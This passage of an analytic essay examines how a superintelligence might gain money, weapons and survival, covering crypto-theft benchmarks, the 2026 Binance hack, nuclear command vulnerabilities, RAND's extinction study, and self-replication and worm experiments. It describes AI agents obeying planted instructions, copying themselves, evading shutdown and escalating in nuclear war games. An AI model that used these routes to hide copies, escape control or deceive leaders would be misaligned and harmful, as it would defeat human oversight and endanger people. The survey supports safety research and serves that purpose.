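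*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger total. An agent using GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulated money from 200 past cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case, but the researchers told it which part of each contract was faulty. Together, the tests are good evidence that agents can use a known flaw to steal money, and weaker evidence that they can find valuable new flaws. All the models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at finding new flaws in ordinary software, so the failures that Peng and colleagues recorded in March are weak evidence of what agents could steal in December.

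Most such thefts are small. In the 539 real cases for which Huang and colleagues could calculate a profit, the median was $49,000, although the largest was $513 million. Defenders can use AI to check their programs first, but these checks can miss flaws. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software of its Coldcard bitcoin wallet, but they missed a flaw that thieves later used to steal over $100 million, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026).

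### What AI did in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. According to Binance's account, summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers prepared for months. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered installer for an AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his role and his colleagues. In September they posed as executives offering a job and tricked another employee into opening a coding assignment that infected his work computer.

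On 20 October, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools from the infected computer to gain control of two more engineers' machines. One of these machines gave them permission to install software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a program that reached Binance's payment authorisation service. According to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*, the program moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and the attackers took other currencies the same day.

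The AI tool used in the hack belonged to the victim, Binance, and nothing published shows that an AI chose the target or planned the attack. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, points out that the tampered installer, the fake recruiter and the stolen credentials did not require a language model. In Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*, Joshua Saxe, another security executive, says that North Korea had hackers who could have carried out the attack before modern AI. Analysts saw signs of automation in the thousands of quick transfers that followed, but an ordinary program can make those.

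The theft is therefore poor evidence of what AI can steal today, but better evidence of what a skilled intruder can steal. Every step Binance described was done through computers, so a superintelligence could in principle have carried out all of them.

### Keeping the money

A machine can't open an ordinary bank account by itself because banks must identify their customers. It would have to use the identity of a willing person or company, or steal one. To hold cryptocurrency, it needs only a private key, a secret number that authorises payments from an address on a blockchain. Companies already supply tools for this, including a kit that lets AI agents make payments on more than 25 blockchains within rules set by the user, according to OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026).

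Marino and Juels argue that this creates dangers that ordinary money does not. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment by changing its own records. On a blockchain, many computers hold copies of the ledger and agree on each new payment, so reversing a payment would require controlling most of those computers. Addresses don't carry names, which makes it hard to discover that an AI is behind a payment, let alone which AI. Because nobody can alter most smart contracts once they are running, a fraudulent one could keep collecting money after people had switched off the AI that wrote it.

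An agent's mistaken payments also can't be reversed. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, followed an instruction planted by an attacker and sent away $100,000.

Marino and Juels concede that these protections have gaps, and the Binance thieves ran into several of those gaps. Much of what they took was in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, and the companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them. The largest issuer, Tether, says it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. Binance puts the total frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen funds.

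The rest was harder to stop, even though its movements were public. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI published 628 of the thieves' addresses and asked services to block them. THORChain, a network that swaps one cryptocurrency for another, does not check identities and, by its own account, does not censor transactions. By late November, over $600 million of the stolen money had passed through it, and another $342 million had passed through a service that mixes many people's coins together, according to CryptoPotato's *Binance Hackers Have Moved $600M Through THORChain*. Some of the money may have gone through THORChain more than once, so the true total could be lower.

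Even THORChain can stop, and it did two days after the theft, when a mistaken refund triggered an emergency pause that blocked everyone, including the thieves. The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026), which describes the pause, also reports that of the first $242 million moved on one blockchain, about $22 million went to fees and poor exchange rates.

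A superintelligence would presumably avoid coins that an issuer can freeze, or swap them within seconds. Swapping billions that fast would be expensive, because the number of buyers at any moment is limited and each large sale pushes the price down. A machine that stole a few million at a time would lose less and attract less attention, but would take years to build a fortune.

### Buying things and hiring people

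Consumers now have agents that can shop for them. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers in December. In the United States, Dots can pay through a ChatGPT wallet that hides the card number from the agent, and the user must approve each payment, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026). A rogue Dot under these controls could spend only its owner's money, and only on purchases the owner had approved. This protection depends on owners reading what they approve, which they may stop doing after many requests.

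A machine with its own cryptocurrency could avoid the card system and its approvals. It could rent computers from sellers who accept cryptocurrency, or hire people online for deliveries, repairs and paperwork. Marino and Juels expect smart contracts to make even criminal hiring easier. A contract could hold a reward and release it automatically when somebody completes the job, so the worker would not have to trust the employer or know that it was an AI. But to confirm that a job outside the blockchain was done, the contract would have to rely on a data feed or a person's report, either of which could be false.

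Money is less useful to a machine where sellers check their customers, as suppliers of dangerous materials may do. A company that rents out advanced chips has few customers who want thousands of them, so it can investigate each one. To pass such checks, a machine would need a front company with human directors and a believable business. People have used front companies for centuries to evade taxes and sanctions, so the checks would hinder a machine more than stop it, but each person involved might reveal the scheme.

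### Crashing a market

A machine could also do damage through markets without acquiring much money. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. American regulators traced the worst of it to an investment firm's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the future level of share prices), worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the selling program sped up. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on that day. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed, but his case shows that one person with a computer can feed false signals to automated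 traders.

An automatic five-second trading halt at the Chicago exchange ended the fall in the futures market. When trading resumed, buyers had returned and prices began to rise. Many firms had withdrawn because they couldn't tell whether the prices were real, and a halt gave them time to check. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades at absurd prices, some as low as a cent a share. American exchanges have since added pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast, and they stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% in a day.

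Cryptocurrency markets have no shared trading halt of this kind. On 10 October 2025, a fall in prices wiped out a record $19 billion of positions that traders had built with borrowed money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Exchanges close such positions automatically when the trader's collateral no longer covers the loan, and these forced sales can push prices down further.

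Central banks worry that AI could make such episodes worse. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models might all sell at once, and that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. Both warnings describe possibilities, not past events. Trading halts would help in both cases, because an exchange can stop accepting a trader's orders without outthinking it. They would help less if an intruder controlled the exchange's software, or if prices were falling because something outside the market, such as the power grid, had failed.

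A machine that ruined the economy could no longer buy much, because money is useful only while other people accept it. After a collapse, few people would trade food or labour for a number on a ledger they might not be able to read. A machine planning to destroy civilisation would therefore have to buy everything it needed beforehand, while banks, police and suppliers were still working. Wealth would stay useful for longer to a machine that left the economy running and gradually bought control of it, which would disempower humans rather than wipe them out.

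## Weapons, and how hard it is to kill everyone

A machine with money could pay willing people to help it, but weapons would let it use force against those who refuse. It could take direct command of armed systems, deceive or persuade the people who command them, or make new weapons.

### Weapons that fire without a person

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) explains how the US military classifies weapons by how much control a person has over them. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon can't attack a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon chooses and attacks targets itself but a supervisor can stop it. In a fully automated system, no person authorises the attack or supervises it.

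Some of these arrangements would be harder for an intruder to take over than others. With a human in the loop, the intruder would have to forge the operator's authorisation or falsify what the operator sees. With a human on the loop, it would only have to cut the supervisor's connection or act before the supervisor noticed. If the weapon were fully automated, an intruder that controlled its software would control the weapon.

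Armed forces are acquiring more weapons of the last two kinds. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). Two Senate bills introduced in June to protect human judgement in warfare have not passed.

A captured drone fleet could kill many people, but different countries' drones run different software, so a flaw in one fleet may not exist in another. Somebody also has to recharge, rearm and repair the drones. Robots that could do general physical work would take over some of this work. RAND warns that if millions of these robots come into use, a single software update might be enough to give a hostile AI control of them. The AI would not have to break into the robots one by one, because their maker's update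 system would reach them all.

### What a nuclear launch requires

Nuclear weapons are the most destructive ones that a machine could try to take over, and people control them far more tightly than drones. The American system is the best documented. It consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe how they fit together. If another country launched missiles, the main steps would be these:

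1. Satellites detect the heat of the launch within minutes, and radars on the ground then track the missiles.
2. Officers in command centres assess the data and inform the president.
3. The president decides whether to respond and how.
4. Commanders send the order as a coded message to missile silos, submarines and bombers.
5. The crews check the message and launch.

Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. Advisers can give an opinion, but they must then pass on the order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains. A missile can travel between continents in under 30 minutes. After subtracting the time for detection and launch, analysts estimate the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide.

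Cortino and Murphy describe the system's governing rule as "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders it and never work without that order. These requirements conflict because every added check against an unauthorised launch could also block an authorised one.

To seize these weapons, a machine would have to send crews an order over military channels that they accepted as genuine, or else bypass the crews altogether. No crew member can launch alone. Much of the equipment is decades old, which makes it unreliable but also harder to reach from the internet. That protection may weaken because the replacement systems rely more on internet-like networks. The Pentagon also plans to connect nuclear command to a wider military network in which AI processes incoming information for commanders, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military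 AI Risks* (2026). Even then, a machine would have to defeat nine countries' systems to seize the whole world's arsenal.

### Why a false warning is likelier than a seizure

If a machine deceived a president into ordering a nuclear strike, the order would be genuine, so the machine would not need to forge any codes and the crews would carry out the order as trained. RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes two forms of such deception, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The "soft" form uses messaging about adversaries and political systems to persuade leaders that a nuclear strike is necessary. The "hard" form uses false technical data, such as sensor readings of missiles that do not exist.

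False warnings of missile attacks have happened without AI. In November 1979, screens in American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

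Both errors were crude, and people caught them by checking another source or by noticing that the attack made no sense. A superintelligence could avoid such mistakes by simulating a large attack during a real crisis, when leaders already expected one. But it would have to falsify the satellite and radar data so that they agreed, and deal with any officer who telephoned to check.

A superintelligence might be able to start a nuclear war using existing missiles. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-assisted hacking could disrupt parts of a nuclear command system in a way that looked like another country's attack. A government whose warning satellites suddenly failed might conclude that an enemy had disabled them before striking.

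The best protection against a false warning is that a president can wait. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* points out that no rule requires the United States to fire when its sensors report incoming missiles, and that its forces could survive a first attack and still retaliate. If the missiles weren't real, waiting half an hour would prove it. This reasoning works best for countries with submarines that an enemy can't find. A country with a small, vulnerable arsenal has more reason to fire early, and a machine would have to deceive only one government, because that government's attack would provoke real retaliation.

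Nobody can put a probability on either route. Deception looks easier because it requires fewer break-ins and benefits from the system's speed, while seizure has to overcome safeguards designed to prevent it.

### How language models behave in nuclear war games

An AI system that was working normally might also give leaders dangerous advice. Armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and support decisions, so researchers have tested how language models act when they play national leaders.

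*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which five models, now several generations old, ran simulated countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate test with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It chose from 30 options, ranging from complete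 surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the opponent's choice. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident, in which the simulation substituted a more extreme action.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning a large nuclear strike on the other country itself. All-out nuclear attack occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule produced it twice when GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

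In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time to the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. A safety test without time pressure could therefore have missed this behaviour.

The game's rules explain some of this aggression. Each turn, the side that had acted more aggressively gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a nuclear strike could bring victory. A human player who wanted to win under those rules might also have escalated. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

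Models may also treat a game differently from a real decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models in the study answered. A model might therefore be more cautious in a real crisis than in Payne's games. But a user who described a real crisis as a game might get advice the model would otherwise withhold.

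These experiments are a good reason not to rely on language models for advice in a nuclear crisis. They are weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would be dangerous more because of its goals than because of poor judgement about escalation.

### What the United States and China have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a written statement, and China's official summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

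The Arms Control Association has collected similar statements that each country has since made on its own. The US Congress declared in its defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human actions. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" when informing and executing such decisions. A Chinese government paper of November 2025 called for humans to control all relevant weapons systems and bear ultimate responsibility.

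President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "major military actions" is narrower than "any military decisions", and would allow an AI to act alone in minor operations.

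VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Without an agreed text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

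The written promises don't define human control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) observed that the nuclear powers have no shared definition of it, and the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce it. A president who has ten minutes to decide and sees only an AI system's summary is in the loop, but may have no practical way to disagree with the system. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

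The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". That seems right. If governments follow the principle, a machine will have fewer weapons it can fire directly, but the principle doesn't protect against false information, because a deceived human would still be making the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends more specific measures for military AI, including independent review, records of what the system did, and tests of how people work with it.

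### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

In a 2025 RAND study, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that they expected the hypothesis to hold because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They examined three ways an AI might overcome those obstacles.

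The first was nuclear war. The team supposed that an AI could somehow fire all of the nine nuclear countries' more than 12,000 warheads. There would still be too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, but there would be less of it than after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team concluded that some people would probably survive. A real war would also involve far fewer warheads, though famine could still kill a large part of humanity. The United States and Russia had only about 3,500 warheads deployed between them in 2024, according to Asia Financial's figures.

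The second was disease, which the machine would have to engineer instead of taking over an existing weapon. An engineered disease has an advantage over a bomb because it spreads by itself. But even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion people, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994%.

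The total makes survival look easier than it would be. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of ten million would have about 1,000 survivors and a village of 500 would probably have none. The survivors would have to find one another and grow food. But the calculation assumes that the disease reaches everyone, and remote communities would cut themselves off as soon as they heard of it. The team thought that diseases with nearly total lethality were probably possible, and that the hardest part would be reaching isolated groups. It could neither determine whether this was a likely route to extinction nor rule it out.

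The third was deliberate heating of the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move toward the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries or longer. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The team called this a true extinction threat that might disprove its hypothesis, though it was unclear how an AI would help cause it.

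Production on that scale would be very hard to hide. Producing 300 megatons over 30 years means 10 million tonnes a year. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of CFC-11, a banned industrial chemical, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. If a secret programme stored its gas and leaked only 0.1% of each year's production, it would release 10,000 tonnes a year, almost as much as the CFC-11 increase. Governments would then have years to find the factories, unless the machine already controlled those governments.

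RAND found that in all three scenarios an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any one were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

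The methods could also be combined. According to The Sociable's account of the study, a disease could be less lethal and still lead to extinction if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people had survived. A small remaining population might also die out in a later natural disaster.

### Unknown methods, and conquest without extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It first objects that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that researchers had thought of. People can't reliably predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are.

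This is a fair criticism of any conclusion that extinction is impossible. Three researchers' failure to find a method is only modest evidence that a superintelligence would also fail. However, readers of the reply complained that it gives no example of a better method, and nobody can assess an unspecified one. Some of RAND's findings also hold however clever the attacker is, because they rest on facts such as the number of existing warheads, the area of the world's farmland and the distance between islands. A superintelligence might find a way around these limits, but anyone who claims it would needs an argument about physics, biology or industry as well as one about intelligence.

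The second objection is stronger. A conqueror rarely kills everyone, because people usually surrender first. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. A machine that gained control this way could then take as long as it needed to do anything else, including killing everyone.

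The Dutch figure makes conquest look too easy. When the Netherlands surrendered, the German army was already deep inside the country, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had died, and the Germans were threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Britain lost about 43,000 civilians to bombing in 1940 and 1941, roughly seven times the Dutch figure as a share of population, and did not surrender. Bombing seems to produce surrender mainly when the attacker can also occupy the country, which would be hard for a machine without soldiers or robots. It might instead find people willing to govern on its behalf, as occupying powers usually do.

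Still, the Observatory is right that RAND's question was too narrow to settle whether AI is an existential threat. The study gives good evidence that a nuclear war started by a machine would probably leave survivors, but that evidence has little bearing on disempowerment. To disempower humanity, a machine would have to defeat or control governments, without having to kill people on the most remote islands. It also would not have to meet one of RAND's four requirements, because the people it ruled could keep its power stations and computers running.

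## Surviving: copies, hardware and human labour

A superintelligence would have to survive people's attempts to stop it before it could rule or kill them. It might do this by keeping copies of itself in places its operators don't know about. But each copy would need a computer to run on, and computers need electricity and repairs that depend on human work.

### Copying a model and running it

Copying a model means copying the file that holds its weights. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, and would fit on an ordinary hard disk. A 10-gigabit-per-second line, which is common in data centres, would transfer it in about 13 minutes. A 100-megabit-per-second home connection would take about 22 hours.

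A file on a disk does nothing until a computer runs it. For every word the model produces, the computer has to read many of the weights, so it needs all of them in fast memory close to its processors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a terabyte of weights would need 13 of them. Newer chips hold up to 288 gigabytes, and four of those might be enough. A very good home graphics card holds 32 gigabytes, so a home computer could not run the model by itself.

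Many small computers can share the work, but they have to pass results to one another for every word. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic ran a model of 26 billion weights on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 300-word message would take about 17 minutes. A trillion-weight model is nearly 40 times as large.

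Compression can help a model fit on poor hardware. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one halves the file, usually with a small loss of quality, and developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one. But a superintelligence that shrank itself this way might lose the abilities that made it dangerous. Saxton put a compressed model of one billion weights on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control, but the model switched on a garage light that was not on the list.

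A machine that couldn't access its own weights might try to train a successor. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested this with a very small language model that trained a new model on its own output. The process took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the new model acquired only part of the original's knowledge. Hintze considers the method technically and economically infeasible for large models at present.

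A machine with money could rent data-centre chips. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an H100 able to do a human software engineer's job should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. Until rents rose that high, a machine that sold such work could easily pay for its own computing. The chips' owner could still cut it off, so it would be safer renting from several suppliers under different names.

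Hintze thinks current models are so large that one spreading secretly would be easy to detect. Air, Volkov and colleagues are less confident in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), because companies that work with AI transfer huge files and run their chips hard every day. An extra copy would be much easier to hide in such a company than in an office where nobody uses AI chips.

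### The parts of an agent

An AI agent has four main parts. The model chooses what to do. A controlling program, which engineers call a harness, sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results. The memory is a set of files that may hold the agent's goals, plans and passwords. Computing power runs the other three parts, which can be on different computers in different countries.

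Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. He told USA Today that if OpenAI cut off an agent that used its model, the harness could switch to a model from Anthropic, another American company or a Chinese one. He added that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can be anywhere on the internet. Shutting down one company's model would not be enough to stop such an agent.

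Nguyen understates how much the model matters by arguing that a model without its harness has no personality and so can't be rogue. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, put different models in charge of the same online service, with the same simple harness. When traffic rose, the agent had to add copies of itself to handle the load. Claude Sonnet 4 never made more copies than the task required, while Qwen-2.5-72b made too many in all ten trials. If an agent switched models, the new one might behave differently or refuse to continue. The agent would also need an account with the new supplier, which the supplier could close. And if there were only one superintelligence, any replacement model would be weaker.

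Removing another part might not stop an agent either. If people deleted its memory, the agent would lose its plans unless it had a backup elsewhere. If they deleted the harness, another running copy could write a new one. Cutting off computing power stops the copies that rely on it, but their files stay on disk, and somebody could restart them. To end an agent for good, people would have to find and delete every copy of its files, or keep the remaining copies from ever getting enough computing power to run.

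### Tests of self-copying

In November 2024 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, published an analysis of what it called rogue replication, in which AI agents get money and computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, which might fund themselves through online fraud and hide in many small groups of computers. The analysis was a forecast about future models rather than a report of what existing ones could do.

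RepliBench, a set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, separately measures the skills a model would need to copy itself. Its 20 kinds of task cover getting hold of weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In one task, the model has to get through a financial service's identity checks. On 11 of these kinds of task, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time in early 2023, and two models had passed 60% by summer 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. The institute saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

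Installing a copy is easier when the model already has access to the other computer. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave models that access. One with 32 billion weights installed a copy of itself in 70% of attempts.

Air and colleagues, who work with the Californian group Palisade Research, added a break-in to the task. Their agents had to find a flaw in a website, steal a password, take over the site's server, and install a model and its harness there. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Excluding attempts in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 33%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded 6% of the time.

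The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model whose weights are public. When that model tried to copy itself, it gained full control of the server in 30 of 47 attempts but produced a working copy in only 9. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of attempts and needed only one data-centre chip.

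In a longer run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next server. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator in which such copying produces about 13,000 copies in 12 hours in the worst case. Companies would struggle to respond that quickly, since they take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a figure Air and colleagues cite.

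But the simulated spread requires thousands of vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues gave their agents each target's address, and they think finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Their targets also had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and an expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared such test environments to "soft jelly".

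*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a test on a more varied network. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, around a model that runs on a single chip. They released it on an isolated network of 33 servers, office computers and household devices, all with common weaknesses. In 15 week-long runs, it gained control of an average of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

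Clark gives the worm's success rates as about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for then copying itself, or about 37% for all three steps together. The worm still reached 62% of the network because other copies retried the machines that earlier attempts had failed to enter. Even a fairly unreliable agent can therefore spread widely if nobody interrupts it.

Guan and colleagues stress that their worm had no single point of control. Infected devices too weak to run the model sent queries to infected machines that could. But this would also help defenders, who could concentrate on the machines with suitable chips, because the other devices would have nothing to direct them without those machines. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so their results can't show how long it would survive against people looking for it.

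As these results came in, AI companies gave self-copying less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once listed self-copying among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

### Spreading through household devices

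In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether AI could spread without data-centre chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) studied household devices such as TV boxes, which are cheap and often poorly secured. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. A more capable model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in simplified tests. Saxton reports that it reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but the researchers had left open a maintenance connection that needed no password.

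Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They expected the number of copies to take days to double, which would give defenders time to act. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* cites their figures for an earlier worm, Mirai, which infected devices of the same kind. When internet providers quarantined infected homes and told the customers, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers were not told.

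By a rough calculation from those figures, if defenders removed AI copies at a steady rate that cleared 92% in 14 days, the population would have to double in less than about four days to grow. At the slower removal rate, that limit would be about a week. A doubling time of "days" could fall on either side of these limits. Mirai was also easier to remove than an AI might be, because restarting a device erased it.

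Futurism reports that Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told the Guardian that a rogue AI would soon be impossible to shut down because it could copy itself onto thousands of machines in many countries. The tests support him on the speed of progress, but they don't show that a dangerous AI could spread this way. The models that fit on the most computers are far too weak to threaten humanity. A superintelligence as large as the biggest current models would be dangerous enough, but it could run only where there were many data-centre chips. It might find a way to make itself much smaller without losing ability, which would remove most of this protection.

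### Chips, electricity and repairs

Even a machine with thousands of hidden copies would rely on human labour. The dependence argument is that a superintelligence could not kill everyone, because the computers it ran on would soon fail without people. RAND's researchers similarly listed the ability to keep running without people among the requirements for causing extinction.

Chips are the hardest part to replace. The most advanced ones come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, and those factories use lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. To make new chips without human help, a superintelligence would have to automate this whole supply chain, including the mines and chemical plants.

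A superintelligence would not need new chips immediately. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% would fail each year at that rate, and about half would still work after seven years.

Electricity would run out much sooner. Power stations need fuel and operators, and the grid needs people to balance supply with demand and repair lines after storms. Most data centres store no more than a few days' diesel for their backup generators. If everyone died suddenly, nearly all the world's computers would probably stop within weeks.

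A small installation with its own power could last much longer. Two servers with eight H100 chips each could hold the trillion-weight model and would draw about 20 kilowatts. Solar panels in a sunny place produce about a fifth of their rated output on average, so 250 400-watt panels could supply the servers, given batteries for the night and some extra power for cooling. One copy might run for years without human help. But it could not make chips or repair anything without robots, and a fire or a burst pipe could destroy it.

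### How much robots can do

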